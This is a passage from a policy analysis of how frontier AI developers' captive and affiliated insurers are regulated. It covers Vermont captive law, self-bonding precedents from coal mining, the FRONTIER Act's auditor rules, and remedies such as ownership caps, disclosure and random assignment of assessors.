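The act gives regulators less control over the price of the insurance policy itself. If a group owned a developer and 60% of its insurer, and the insurer charged the developer $10 million for $10 billion of cover when a fair price was $20 million, the price would break the act's rule on fair terms. But ordinary insurance policies are not on the list of dealings that need advance notice, and they are exempt from the duty to report guarantees. The regulator might only see the price in a later examination. It would then have to decide whether $10 million or $20 million was fair, which depends on whether the yearly chance of an accident was 0.1% or 0.2%.

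Many connections between a developer and its insurer fall outside the act. An investor with 5% of both companies would not normally make them affiliates, and neither would an insurer's founder having once worked at the developer. The insurer's reliance on the developer's models would not normally do so either, because the definition of control excludes power that comes from an ordinary commercial contract.

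The act regulates an insurer's investment in an affiliated developer more closely. The insurer in the example would have to give notice before its stake passed $100 million, or 2.5% of its surplus, and the regulator could refuse to count the shares as an asset. If the developer ran the insurer's claims software and the insurer failed, the developer would have to let the official who took over the insurer obtain the records and the software. These rules apply only if the developer is an affiliate.

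Regulators may not object even when they receive notice. The model act covers large reinsurance contracts between affiliates, yet Koijen and Yogo found that by 2012 life insurers had passed $364 billion of obligations to shadow reinsurers in their own groups.

### What captives escape

The model act leaves each state to decide whether to include captives, and Vermont mostly leaves them out. Under *Laws applicable*, a section of Vermont's insurance code, provisions outside the chapter on captives apply to captives only if that chapter refers to them. The chapter does not extend the holding-company rules to pure captives. *A Captive Insurer Template for Corporate Governance Standards*, a trade article, notes that captives are also not strictly subject to the rules requiring ordinary insurers to describe their governance to regulators each year.

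In some ways, however, the captive statute published by the Vermont General Assembly is stricter than the model act:

| | Ordinary insurer under the model act | Vermont pure captive | Vermont risk retention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on dealings with affiliates | Yes | No general duty | Yes |
| Fair terms with affiliates | Yes | No general rule | Yes |
| Loan to an affiliate | Notice if large | Written approval for any amount | Notice if large |
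| Dividend | Notice if unusually large | Approval | Approval |
| Independent directors | One-third, if the state adopts this option | None | A majority, but owners count as independent |

(A risk retention group is an insurer that covers only its owners' liabilities.)

Before it gets a licence, a captive must also submit its coverage, limits and rates for approval and give evidence that the companies it insures have adequate programmes for preventing losses. For a frontier developer's captive, Vermont's insurance regulator would therefore have to judge how well the developer tests and guards its models. The application stays confidential, so customers and other governments would not automatically learn what the regulator concluded.

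Vermont requires a pure captive to hold at least $250,000 in capital, which is 0.025% of a $1 billion policy. The regulator can demand more, but the statute has no formula that would force it to demand the full $1 billion. The captive must hold all the required capital in cash, securities, an approved trust or a bank's letter of credit, so a parent's promise to supply money later would not count.

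Pure captives are also exempt from the investment limits on ordinary insurers, unless the regulator decides that an investment threatens the captive's ability to pay. A captive could therefore start with most of its money in AI shares. If it failed, no state guaranty fund would pay its claims, because Vermont bars captives and those they insure from these funds. The regulator must examine each captive at least every five years, and a fast-growing developer could release many new models between examinations.

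### Governance of risk retention groups

A 1986 federal law lets businesses with similar liabilities jointly own an insurer called a risk retention group. Once one state licenses the group, it can insure its members nationwide. Healthcare accounts for a little over 30% of these groups (Deems, 2026). Frontier developers could use this structure for the mutual in the earlier example, in which five developers each bought $2 billion of cover.

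State regulators tightened governance standards for risk retention groups in 2011, partly because of a critical 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to NAIC's *The Model Risk Retention Act* (2018), the new standards became a condition of accreditation in 2017 for states that license the groups.

The Vermont General Assembly's *Risk retention groups chartered in this State* contains one version of these standards. It requires a majority of the group's board and all members of its audit committee to be independent, and it requires the group to have a code of ethics that covers conflicts of interest.

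However, the statute treats any owner of the group as independent, along with the officers and employees of the companies it insures, unless they have some other significant tie. Executives of the five developers could therefore fill every seat on the board. The independence rule makes more sense as protection against the outside firms that manage many of these groups, which could otherwise overpay themselves. Contracts with these firms can last no more than five years and need approval from both the independent directors and the regulator. These rules would not stop the five developers from agreeing to be lenient when they inspect one another.

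Vermont also applies its risk-based capital rules, which tie an insurer's minimum capital to the risks it takes. But the regulator can decline to enforce them if it decides that the members have enough money to support the group. A member can offer $100 million of net assets as evidence, which is only 5% of one developer's $2 billion policy. The regulator can also decline to enforce the rules if every member is a large enough buyer of insurance. Vermont's definition requires only 25 full-time employees, a full-time insurance manager and $25,000 of premiums a year.

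The five developers could avoid the governance standards by forming what Vermont calls an industrial insured captive, which can also cover a group of businesses. It needs only $500,000 in capital and does not have to appoint independent directors. It would not have a risk retention group's right to operate nationwide, so it might need a fronting insurer in other states.

Vermont also allows risk retention groups to cover punitive damages. If courts adopted Weil's proposal for large punitive awards after near misses, a group owned by the developers could pay them. Its members would then have a reason to monitor one another, but the developer at fault would lose less than if it paid the award alone.

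### Tax reports on small captives

The IRS's *Micro-Captive Listed Transactions and Micro-Captive Transactions of Interest* (2025) requires some small captives and their owners to report themselves to the agency. It concerns captives that choose to pay tax only on their investment income, an option available in 2026 to those with premiums of no more than $2.9 million. The IRS suspects that some owners pay their captives inflated premiums, deduct them and then borrow the money back.

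According to Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*, the microcaptive reporting rule applies where the insured business or its owners hold at least 20% of the captive. They must report a "transaction of interest" if the captive has lent money back to them tax-free or its losses are less than 60% of its premiums. If the captive has lent money back and its losses are below 30% of premiums, the arrangement is a "listed transaction", which the IRS presumes to be tax avoidance.

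A federal court in Tennessee upheld the whole rule in March 2026, and the company that challenged it appealed. In April a court in Texas struck down the "listed transaction" label because the IRS had not shown that most of the arrangements it described avoided tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026). The court left the "transaction of interest" rule in place. Another Texas court upheld that rule in June, according to Captive International's *IRS micro-captive ‘transaction of interest’ rules upheld in Ryan LLC case* (2026).

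The captive in the running example charges its parent $2 million a year for $1 billion of cover, which keeps its premiums below the limit for the special tax treatment. If it chose that treatment, it would have to report to the IRS, because its parent owns all of it and it might go decades without a claim. It would probably also fail the tests for being insurance. But the IRS is looking for premiums that are too high, while the danger to victims comes from premiums and capital that are too low. If the captive sold $2 billion of cover for $4 million, its premiums would exceed the limit and the reporting rule would not apply.

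### Captives in the European Union

The EU's main insurance law, Solvency II, applies to captives. They need enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, and they must generally publish a yearly report on their finances. A captive that covers only its own group can use simpler capital calculations, but not if it provides liability insurance that the law makes compulsory. If a European country required frontier developers to carry liability insurance, any captive providing it would have to use the full calculations.

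The 0.5% standard is a poor fit for a captive with one very rare risk. If an accident has a 0.2% yearly chance, the captive would have no claims in 99.8% of years, so in theory it could meet the standard with almost no capital. The standard formula does not depend only on that estimate, and supervisors can demand more capital in some cases, but they would have to recognise that the usual measure of safety is misleading here.

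### When companies may rely on their own funds

In some industries, the law makes companies prove in advance that they could pay for an accident or a clean-up. These financial responsibility laws often let a rich company use its own balance sheet:

| Company | Amount it must cover | Test for using its own funds | Can an affiliate guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a large reactor | First $500 million of harm to the public | The regulator accepts that it has "adequate resources" | If the regulator approves |
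| Same operator | Its yearly share of another plant's accident | Yearly proof, such as cash flow available within three months | If the regulator approves |
| Oil shipper | A legal limit that depends on the ship | Working capital and net worth each at least equal to that amount | Yes, if the guarantor passes the same test |
| Offshore driller in federal waters | $35 million to $150 million, depending on the worst likely spill | Enough net worth or unpledged assets | Yes, a parent or affiliate that passes the test |

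The shipping test counts only assets in the United States but subtracts liabilities worldwide. This is a useful precaution because American victims might struggle to collect from a company whose assets are abroad.

Regulators can also require a margin of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a parent company's guarantee for the cost of dismantling a reactor, but one of its tests requires the parent to have tangible net worth, which excludes assets such as brand names, of at least six times that cost. Under that test, a developer with $10 billion of tangible net worth could guarantee about $1.7 billion. Under the shipping test, it could guarantee the full $10 billion if it also had enough working capital.

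The required amounts matter as much as the tests. BP put the cost of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at about $65 billion, more than 400 times the maximum an offshore driller must cover in advance. BP was rich enough to pay, but a smaller company could have met the legal requirement and still left most of the harm uncompensated.

A balance sheet can also make a developer look financially safer than it is. Anthropic's $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments might let it pass the shipping test for a $20 billion accident. The test would leave out most of its roughly $450 billion of cloud computing commitments, because companies generally do not record future purchases as liabilities until the supplier delivers.

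### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

American coal companies must restore the land they mine and provide a financial guarantee that the work will happen. Most either put up collateral or buy a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay. But GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) explains that federal law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the mining company's own promise to pay. Companies liked self-bonds because they cost nothing, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*.

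The federal coal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), set minimum tests in 1983. Under the rule published by OSMRE, a company needed five years of continuous operation and one of the following:

- a credit rating of A or better;
- tangible net worth of at least $10 million, plus certain financial ratios;
- at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, plus certain financial ratios.

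A coal mining company's self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth. A parent company that met the tests for self-bonding could guarantee a subsidiary's promise. In 1988, OSMRE's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* let other companies act as guarantors too.

Coal prices then fell, and three of the largest producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy had $2.2 billion of self-bonds between them (Insurance Journal), more than half of the $3.9 billion outstanding nationally in June 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

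By then it was hard for regulators to demand better guarantees. Peabody told the bankruptcy court that securing the full amount would force it to stop mining, according to Wyoming Public Media (2016). Wyoming, New Mexico and Indiana settled for the right to collect up to $176 million if Peabody abandoned its clean-up during the bankruptcy. Carrier Management (2016) put this at about 15% of Peabody's $1.2 billion of self-bonds.

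The outcome was better than those deals suggested:

- Alpha agreed to replace its self-bonds in Wyoming after federal officials threatened to block the transfer of its mining leases, according to the Wyoming Mining Association. It kept some self-bonds in West Virginia.
- Arch's bankruptcy plan required it to replace all $485.5 million of its self-bonds in Wyoming, according to Earthjustice.
- Peabody left bankruptcy in April 2017 with $1.26 billion of surety bonds in place of its unsecured promises, as the Casper Star Tribune (2017) reported.

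The companies survived, so the public did not have to pay the $2.2 billion. Regulators also had leverage because the companies needed permits and leases to keep mining. A frontier developer that had already caused a $20 billion accident would owe the money at once, and regulators could not get more for the victims by threatening to close it.

The Labor Department let some coal companies insure themselves for the benefits they owed workers with black lung disease. Historically, it did not make them post security for their full liability, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Black Lung Benefits Act*. Three companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, and responsibility for an estimated $865 million of benefits moved to a federal trust fund.

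The clean-up rules changed little after the bankruptcies. In August 2016 OSMRE advised states not to accept new self-bonds, and the next month it announced plans to consider changing its rules. It withdrew the advice in 2017. In 2018 GAO asked Congress to consider ending self-bonds, because regulators found it hard to judge a company's finances and to get a replacement bond once the company no longer qualified. The current federal rules in the eCFR still define a self-bond as an agreement that the company signs, with or without a corporate guarantor.

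The mining industry reasonably objected that a ban would put more strain on the companies that sell surety bonds. These companies already backed about 76% of coal clean-up guarantees, according to IEEFA, and GAO heard doubts about whether some of them could pay in a deeper downturn. The problem would be worse for frontier developers, because outside insurers sell them so little cover.

### What the rules would catch at a developer's captive

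Suppose Vermont licenses the thinly funded captive described earlier, which backs a $1 billion policy with $100 million in bonds and the developer's promise to provide the rest.

| Method | Closest existing rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Confidential yearly accounts filed in Vermont | The regulator could see how little money the captive held | Victims and customers would not see it |
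| Approval | Vermont's rules on loans and dividends | An attempt to move the $100 million back to the developer | The $900 million that the developer never paid in |
| Capital | The regulator's power to demand more than $250,000 | The missing $900 million, if the regulator insisted on it | Harm above the $1 billion limit |
| Independence | Board rules for risk retention groups | Nothing, because they do not apply to pure captives | Lenient pricing and inspection |
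| Prohibition | Bans on self-bonds in other industries | The whole arrangement, if a law required outside cover | Nothing today, because these bans do not cover AI |

The last row has some precedent. GAO compared clean-up guarantees for coal, other minerals, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only coal companies could use their own promise as the guarantee.

A capital rule would help victims of a $1 billion accident the most, but only if the regulator assumed that the captive might have to pay its full policy limit at any time. Coal regulators let companies promise to pay no more than a quarter of their tangible net worth, but this limit did not protect the regulators when the whole industry lost value at once. A rule for AI captives would therefore have to cover how a captive invests its capital as well as how much it holds.

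## Disclosure rules and prohibitions proposed for frontier AI

American lawmakers have begun writing rules to keep safety auditors independent of the frontier AI developers they audit, but no US frontier AI bill appears to mention captive insurers or other insurers affiliated with a developer. The main proposals for regulating a developer's choice of insurer therefore come from two researchers, Trout and Weil.

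### Trout's insurance requirement

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies carry insurance. Under the first, many developers and the businesses that use their models would need cover for a wide range of harms, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers would be allowed to exclude catastrophes and almost certainly would do so. The richest developers would use their own captive insurers. Trout thinks such a law would achieve little, although insurers would probably be willing to sell the cover.

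He prefers a law with a narrower scope and much higher limits:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes that the law named.
- Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure, or system-wide failures involving large numbers of AI agents.
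- The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best, and could not be a pure captive.

An ordinary insurer that takes too much risk may lose its rating and then its customers. A captive insurer's only customer is its owner, so Trout expects it to take whatever risks the owner wants and ignore a downgrade. He adds that if the richest developers could insure themselves, smaller ones might find no cover, which would weaken competition. He also opposes letting developers meet the requirement just by holding a minimum amount of money, because that would not address overconfidence or the race for market share.

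A developer could get around a ban that covered only pure captives by having its captive sell a small policy to an outsider, so that the captive no longer counted as pure. It could also buy a policy from a highly rated fronting insurer that passed all the risk back to the captive. Victims would then have the fronting insurer's promise to pay, but no outsider would expect to lose much money, so nobody would have a strong reason to inspect the developer. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how much risk an insurer could pass back to the developer's group.

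In the running example, the precautions cost $15 million and save the developer $10 million a year in expected damages. If the developer had $2 billion of outside cover, priced at the expected claims, the precautions would also cut its premium by $2 million, bringing the total saving to only $12 million. At that pricing, the cover would have to exceed $5 billion before the savings outweighed the cost.

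The insurer could still require the precautions as a condition of cover. It could also offer a larger discount if its premium were well above expected claims. Trout estimates annual premiums at 6% to 10% of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, but gives no price for larger ones. At the same rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a discount of just over $5 million would change the developer's decision.

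### Weil's duties for insurers

Weil wants insurers to replace independent verification organizations (IVOs) in assessing developers' safety. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would judge the models. But he accepts that when a catastrophe is too large for an insurer to pay for, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

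Weil calls such disclosure standard practice, because insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. The precedent is weaker for frontier developers, because insurers outside the admitted market generally do not have to make these filings. A standard policy form also does not include the insurer's assessment of how dangerous a particular customer is.

An estimate would be hard to prove false. If an insurer put the yearly chance of an accident at 0.1% and one happened the next year, the estimate might still have been reasonable. A court could more easily decide whether the insurer had invented a test result or falsely reported that the developer took the $15 million precautions.

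Liability would also deter false reports better if a regulator could detect and punish them before an accident, for example by having someone else repeat a random sample of the tests. After an accident, the insurer may have no money left to pay a penalty. If an insurer with $5 billion sold a $5 billion policy based on a false assessment, a $20 billion accident would force it to spend all its money on the policy.

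Weil's argument depends on the insurer risking its own money, which a captive does not meaningfully do. But his article does not discuss captives, and a law based on it would have to exclude them explicitly.

Other proposals would increase liability without requiring insurance. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. The bill's thresholds include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, and developers that release model weights would remain liable for foreseeable harm for five years. The summary lists no duty to carry insurance or prove that they have the money to pay. The developer in the example could lose no more than its $10 billion, so it would still decline the precautions.

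### Auditor rules in the FRONTIER Act

Congress could adapt the FRONTIER Act's rules on auditors to cover insurers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives provides for two kinds of outside check. Developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Several rules address conflicts of interest:

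- **Ownership.** A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other.
- **Pay.** The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's results.
- **Disclosure.** The audit report must explain how the auditor manages conflicts and list any conflicts of the people who worked on it. The developer must publish a redacted copy.
- **IVO funding.** The Commerce Department must write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and make IVOs report where their money comes from. It may license only those that have shown their independence from the AI industry.

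The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

The bill does not define "financial interest". Read literally, the ban covers stakes that the developer and the auditor hold in each other, but not their founders' stakes. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann's investment in the insurance startup AIUC would therefore not by itself stop Anthropic from hiring AIUC as its auditor. There is no sign that Anthropic plans to do so. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules for IVOs, since it must ensure that they are independent of the whole industry.

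The FRONTIER Act would also create a register of who owns each large developer. A privately held developer would have to name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, including anyone who had held one in the previous five years. A listed developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more. If Anthropic completed its stock market listing, it would no longer have to name an insurer that owned 10% of its shares.

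Federal securities law partly fills this gap, because it already requires anyone with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report the stake publicly. But neither rule would require disclosure of an insurer's $2 billion stake in a developer worth $200 billion, because the stake would be only 1% of the developer, even if it was a third of the insurer's assets. The register would also omit every captive insurer, because the developer owns its captive and the register lists only the developer's owners.

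Congress would have to fix the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate before using the bill to regulate captives. The bill describes affiliates as companies connected by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would exclude a captive that the developer owned directly. New York's bill avoids this problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard instead of differing state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. A state could probably still require developers to buy insurance, because insurance is not on that list. But if the state also required the insurer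 to assess the developer's safeguards, as Weil wants, a court might find that federal law overrides the assessment requirement. The bill would leave general insurance law in place, including Vermont's rules for captive insurers.

### Whether an insurer could serve as the auditor

Weil suggests adding an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, with insurers doing the verification. The bill's existing conflict rules might prevent this.

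Suppose an unrelated insurer sells the developer a $5 billion policy and also wants to be its auditor. The insurer has no "financial interest" in the developer if the term means owning shares or lending money. It does have one if the term means any stake in how the developer fares, because an accident could cost the insurer $5 billion. The developer would also have an interest in the insurer, since it would rely on the insurer to pay. The narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better, because auditors who own a developer's shares gain from hiding problems, whereas an insurer loses money if it overlooks one.

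The rule on pay is a bigger obstacle. The expected claims on the $5 billion policy are $10 million a year without the precautions and $5 million with them. A premium that tracked risk would therefore be $5 million higher if the insurer's audit found the precautions missing. If the premium counts as payment for the audit, the bill forbids this, because the payment would depend on the audit's result. Yet tying the premium to risk gives the developer a reason to be careful.

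An amendment could exclude insurance policies from the definition of "financial interest" and let premiums depend on the audit's findings. The ban should still apply to an insurer that the developer owns. Alternatively, the insurer could hire a separate firm to do the audit for a fixed fee. This would also require an amendment, since the bill requires the developer to hire the auditor.

The bill's treatment of liability also conflicts with Weil's proposal. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The earlier discussion draft also included immunity for IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

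Immunity may persuade cautious experts to become IVOs, because one lawsuit over a $20 billion accident could ruin a small assessment firm. But it removes the liability that Weil wants for false assessments. Also, because the immunity covers "all claims for loss" resulting from the catastrophe, an insurer that became an IVO might argue that it did not have to pay claims on its own policy. Congress would need to exclude insurance policies from the immunity.

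### State schemes and Anthropic's draft bill

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (A9449) would replace the text of a safety law the state adopted in 2025. An office in the Department of Financial Services would keep an ownership register with the same 5% and 50% thresholds as the federal bill. Developers would have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the bill does not require those evaluators to be independent. Placing the office in that department could still help, because the department regulates insurers and has already examined the private accounts of life insurers' captives.

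California's SB 813 would have accredited private bodies to set safety standards and protected developers that met them from lawsuits. Weil reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session. This protection would have been especially harmful if the assessor was lenient, because the developer would have had less reason to be careful and its insurer would have had less to pay.

Connecticut went further than other states by enacting a pilot programme for IVOs in House Bill 5222, listed as Public Act 26-100 in UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs and requires an evaluation of the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, noted when the bill passed that companies can choose whether to take part. Certification would help a company defend itself in court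 without giving it full immunity. The pilot could show how assessors behave when companies can stop using them, but it will probably reveal little about rare catastrophes.

To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that developers hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them. To qualify, evaluators would certify their independence, which could mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. The framework also suggests waiting periods before evaluators take jobs with developers, and a common industry fund to pay for evaluations. Government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Following federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

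Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and pitched it privately to lawmakers in October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Press accounts do not mention the common fund or random assignment, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early draft that would override some state rules on outside evaluation. The bill would regulate few companies besides Anthropic, so lawmakers have reason to check what it leaves out.

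| Proposal | Status | Rules for assessors | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees as of September 2026 | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on results | Protects IVOs from most lawsuits |
| New York A9449 | Bill to replace the text of a 2025 law | No independence rule | Creates no new right to sue |
| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | State accredits the private body | Would have shielded developers that met its standards |
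| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in 2026 | State approves up to five IVOs | Certification helps in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft as of November 2026 | Registration; pay cannot depend on results | The framework opposes immunity for developers |

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic disagreed with other technology companies about it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a federal bill, whose text was not yet public.

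### Four remedies compared

Lawmakers could deal with insurers connected to the developers they cover in at least four ways. They could ban developers from buying legally required insurance from an insurer in which they own shares, or cap the stake. They could require both companies to disclose the connection. Or they could have the government choose the safety assessor at random and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to.

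The table applies each remedy to three insurers. The first is the thinly funded captive from earlier sections, which backs a $1 billion policy with $100 million of bonds and its parent's promise. The second is a mutual that five developers own equally. The third is an insurer in which a developer's group has 20% of the shares but most of the votes.

| Remedy | Pure captive | Mutual | Insurer with a 20% stake |
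|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ownership | Captive's policy no longer counts | Blocks the mutual too | Group must sell its shares or the developer must buy elsewhere |
| 10% cap on shares | Captive's policy no longer counts | Blocks the mutual too | Group may sell half its shares but keep control |
| Disclosure alone | Reveals the missing $900 million | Reveals how members split the costs | Reveals the link but leaves the price unchanged |
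| Random assignment and pooled fees | Better safety report, same $100 million | Members cannot pick a lenient inspector | Makes a price that is too low easier to spot |

A ban on captives would work only if the law also required insurance. Otherwise a developer could close its captive and pay losses from its general funds, and victims would lose the $100 million the captive had set aside. Coal regulators faced a similar choice when they considered ending self-bonds, since a mining company would need another guarantee to replace its own promise.

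A strict ban would also prevent the developers from forming a mutual, the outcome Trout considers best. A 10% ownership cap would do the same, because a mutual would need at least ten equal owners and there are only about five to eight frontier developers. Ten percent is the threshold for presumed control in the insurance regulators' model law. A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, an advocate of private AI governance, sets the threshold at 25% of voting interests. Five equal members would each hold 20%, but if two left, the remaining three would each hold a third and exceed the threshold. Exempting mutuals and regulating how they inspect their members would be simpler.

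A cap could make a minority stake more harmful. Suppose the insurer in which the group owns a 20% stake undercharges the developer by $10 million. The group gains $8 million, because it bears a fifth of the insurer's loss. If a cap forced the group to sell half its shares but left it in control of the insurer, it would gain $9 million. Its yearly saving from the precautions would fall from $12 million to $11 million, further below the $15 million they cost. The cap should therefore also apply to votes, board seats and other forms of control. Ball's definition covers some of these, since it includes the right to appoint most of the board and any other controlling influence.

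Limits on how much of a developer an insurer may own do not address the danger that the insurer will run out of money when the developer's shares lose their value. An insurer with $6 billion of assets and a $5 billion policy could still pay the full claim after those shares became worthless only if it held no more than $1 billion of them. A regulator could refuse to count the developer's shares, however small the stake, among the assets backing the developer's policy.

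Disclosure would cost little and would work with any kind of insurer. It would help people who could act on it, such as a hospital chain that could demand better cover before signing a contract, or a reinsurer that could charge more. It would do little for people who might catch an engineered virus, because they have no contract with the developer to renegotiate. A regulator that saw the developer's captive insurer had only $100 million would need the power to demand more capital.

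Random assignment has the best evidence, from the Gujarat trial, although that trial combined it with other changes and tested auditors, not insurers. Another problem for AI is that few evaluators are qualified. If only two firms could test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, a developer would soon know both well, and each firm might hope to work for the developer later.

The common fund would remove an evaluator's fear of losing a particular client. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, a strict evaluator could keep its share of the $25 million even if one of them complained. The developers might still agree to shrink the fund if all the evaluators became too strict, so the government would have to set the contributions. A well-run fund could not make a poorly funded insurer able to pay claims, but it would be especially useful to a mutual, because careful members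 could trust that an inspector had not been lenient with a careless one.

### If no outside insurer will sell

The strongest argument against a ban is that developers might be unable to buy the required cover from an unconnected insurer. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion he wants to require. CSIS describes insurers as already withdrawing from AI risks. If no unconnected insurer sold the cover, a developer could comply with the law only by stopping the work that requires it.

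Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". Which of them is right depends on why the developer cannot get cover. A very high price may mean that insurers have studied the developer and found it dangerous. But if no insurer will quote a price, they may all lack the capital or data to do so, and even a very careful developer would have to stop.

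Trout proposes letting developers form a mutual and threatening to make the insurance industry form a compulsory pool if they do not. Both would take time to set up, so lawmakers could at first require only as much cover as outside insurers would sell, then raise the amount as the market grew. He also suggests that the required cover could depend on a developer's level of activity, so that smaller companies could afford it.

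Another option is to accept captives temporarily under strict rules. These could require the captive to hold the full $2 billion in government bonds, beyond the parent's reach, and to publish its accounts. This would protect victims much better than a parent's promise. Holding the bonds would cost the group $40 million a year, assuming a capital cost of 2%. Outside insurance would cost $120 million to $200 million if insurers sold $2 billion of cover at the 6% to 10% that Trout expects for smaller policies.

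That difference could make the exception permanent. At those prices, a developer would save at least $80 million a year by staying with its captive, so it would have little reason to help create a market for outside cover. Like any captive without reinsurance, the captive would also give the developer no new reason to take the $15 million precautions. Lawmakers would need to set an end date, or require the developer to buy whatever outside cover was available before its captive could supply the rest.
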